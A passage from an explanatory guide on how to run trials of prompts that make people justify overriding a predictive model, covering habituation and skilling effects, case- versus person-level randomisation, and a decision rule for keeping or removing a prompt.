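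The comparison between the prompt and no-prompt arms should cover every decision, including those that never triggered a prompt. In the pneumonia trial, most of the change came from doctors' first choice of drug. When a prompt changes first choices, the cases that still trigger it aren't comparable with those that would have triggered it in the no-prompt arm. Dividing the cases by something the prompt can't affect, such as whether the model's prediction was right, is safer. Evaluators should also check unprompted decisions for new mistakes, because people may start to take the absence of a prompt as approval.

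The Kenyan trial found better-rated treatment plans but did not establish that fewer treatments failed, so final outcomes matter as well as expert ratings. Raters should not know which arm a case came from or see the typed reason, because a well-written reason can make a poor decision look careful. If outcomes are visible only for some decisions, such as those to release a defendant, the analysis must also account for this selective labels problem.

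People can make the right decision for bad reasons. When Tao and colleagues read what students had written about the invented theory, only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. More said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and those students would presumably have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. Reading a sample of people's reasons can therefore help show whether a prompt is likely to work on other kinds of error.

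Finally, the trial should measure how long people spend on every decision, including those they abandon. A prompt that adds 30 seconds to a decision may save time later if people learn from it. But its burden may be greater than it appears if people start avoiding difficult cases.

### Repeated exposure

People may respond differently to their two-hundredth prompt than to their first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published since 2023 and found that only 51 took this possibility into account. Three-quarters of the trials took place in artificial settings, and a typical participant made 28 decisions, fewer than some doctors make in a day.

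They define four effects, which a trial with four groups and two periods can estimate. The percentages below are invented and show how often each group decides correctly just after the second period begins.

| | First period | Second period | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always prompted** | Prompt | Prompt | 77% |
| **Never prompted** | No prompt | No prompt | 74% |
| **Late start** | No prompt | Prompt | 82% |
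| **Early stop** | Prompt | No prompt | 72% |

- The *immediate effect* compares people who have just started to receive prompts with people who never have. Here it is a gain of 8 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who are used to prompts with people who have just started. Here it is a loss of 5 points.
- The *global effect* compares people who have always had prompts with people who never have. It is the sum of the other two, a gain of 3 points.
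- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost their prompts with people who never had any. Here it is a loss of 2 points, which suggests that people have come to depend on the prompt.

A one-day trial would have shown the 8-point gain, and the organisation would have been disappointed a few months later. A prompt can also do harm at first until people learn to use it well, in which case they may only need some practice before it goes live.

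The numbers don't show why a benefit fades. People might have stopped reading the prompt or started obeying it without thinking, and these problems need opposite remedies. Counting right and wrong overrides separately helps to tell them apart. Both counts drift back towards their old levels if people ignore the prompt, and keep falling if people obey it blindly. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing people.

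The full design, the *stepped double wedge*, extends the four groups over more periods. Some people always receive assistance, some never do, and the others start or stop at staggered times. Five periods require ten schedules, so the design is only practical with a large staff. It also assumes the model stays the same throughout. If an organisation retrains its model halfway through, it cannot tell whether a change in the results came from the people or the model.

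### Randomising by case or by person

A hospital can randomise each case, so that every doctor sees prompts for some patients and not for others, or it can randomise doctors, so that each one always or never sees them. Randomising cases is efficient because it compares each doctor with herself. But it assumes that a prompt in one case doesn't affect later cases, and much of a good prompt's effect is on later cases. If a doctor learns from prompts to start with the standard drug, she will also start with it for patients in the no-prompt arm. Both arms then improve, and the trial finds little or no difference between them.

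Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three other ways in which cases can affect one another, using judges who see risk scores:

- *Exposure:* judges pay more attention to scores when they see them often. A judge who sees them in half of all cases might ignore them in order to treat defendants consistently.
- *Capacity:* judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings, so they respond less as warnings multiply.
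- *Low trust:* judges respond less after seeing the model make mistakes.

A trial that randomises cases can underestimate or overestimate the effect of the full system. Suppose people withdraw 30% of their flagged departures when half their cases can trigger a flag, and 40% when all of them can. The trial's estimate of 30% would then be too low for the full system. The estimate can be too high if people have time to investigate only ten flags a day. They may look into all ten that appear during the trial, but only half of the 20 that appear once every case can trigger a flag.

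Raji and Liu illustrate the problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw risk scores for even-numbered cases only. The original researchers tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no clear sign that they did. But their test could only detect effects of the order of the cases. The judge would have seen scores about half the time in any order, so the test could not detect a reaction to that overall share. When Raji and Liu used the trial's data to simulate several judges who did react to it, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. These simulations show how large the bias could be, but they don't measure the bias in the actual trial.

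Wang and Baiocchi's formulas suggest that randomising cases is particularly likely to understate the benefit of a tool that teaches people when to trust it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and each person sees its advice on half their cases. If seeing the advice on every case would gradually make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it is right, a long trial understates the improvement in accuracy by 6 points. If it would make them 20 points more likely to agree when the model is right and 20 points less likely when it is wrong, the trial understates the improvement by 10 points. Growing distrust of the model's errors instead makes the tool look better than it is.

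Randomising people avoids these biases but needs many more of them. In simulations where people gradually came to agree with the model more, the stepped double wedge needed at least 175 or so decision-makers to give more accurate estimates than randomising cases when exposure had a strong effect, and nearly 3,700 when it had a weak one. If the organisation only wants the global effect, splitting people into those who always receive prompts and those who never do is more efficient. With 15 staff, randomising cases may be the better choice, as long as the organisation doesn't treat the result as a forecast of what full use would do.

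People also influence their colleagues. Doctors on the same ward discuss what the system recommends and compete for the same intensive-care beds. If this influence is likely, the trial should randomise whole wards or hospitals, as the antibiotic trials did. The number of wards or hospitals then limits the precision of the result, even if each treats many patients.

### When to keep, change or remove a prompt

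The organisation should write down its rule before seeing the results. Measured over all decisions and after people have got used to it, a prompt is worth keeping if

$$\text{wrong departures prevented} > \text{relative harm} \times \text{right departures lost} + \text{cost of the prompts}$$

This calculation applies the break-even rule to a trial's results, again measuring the burden of prompting in errors. In the 1,000-case example, suppose all 260 departures trigger a prompt and, as before, 20 prompts are as burdensome as one error. The total burden is then equivalent to 13 errors. Each prompt prevents 80 wrong departures, but Prompt A also prevents 50 right ones, while Prompt B prevents only 5. If preventing a right departure is as bad as allowing a wrong one, Prompt A has a net benefit of 17 errors and Prompt B has a net benefit of 62. If it is twice as bad, Prompt A has a net loss of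 33 errors, while Prompt B still has a net benefit of 57.

- **Keep the prompt** if the whole confidence interval for the net benefit is above zero and no cheaper arm does as well.
- **Change it** if it prevents wrong departures but loses too many right ones. Calculate the net benefit for each type of case and stop prompting where it is negative. If the delay or the flag alone did as well as the full prompt, use that instead.
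- **Remove it** if even the top of the interval is too small to matter, or if the right departures lost clearly outweigh the wrong ones prevented.
- **Extend the trial** if the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and real harm. Set an end date, so that an unproven prompt does not become permanent because nobody decided to remove it.

If people with the best prompt still do worse than the model alone, as with Prompt A, the organisation should also ask why a person makes the final decision in those cases. There may still be a good reason, such as a legal requirement or a rare error that only a person would catch.

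After the trial, a small random group should keep working without the prompt. When the model, the staff or the cases change, that group will show whether the prompt is still worth having.
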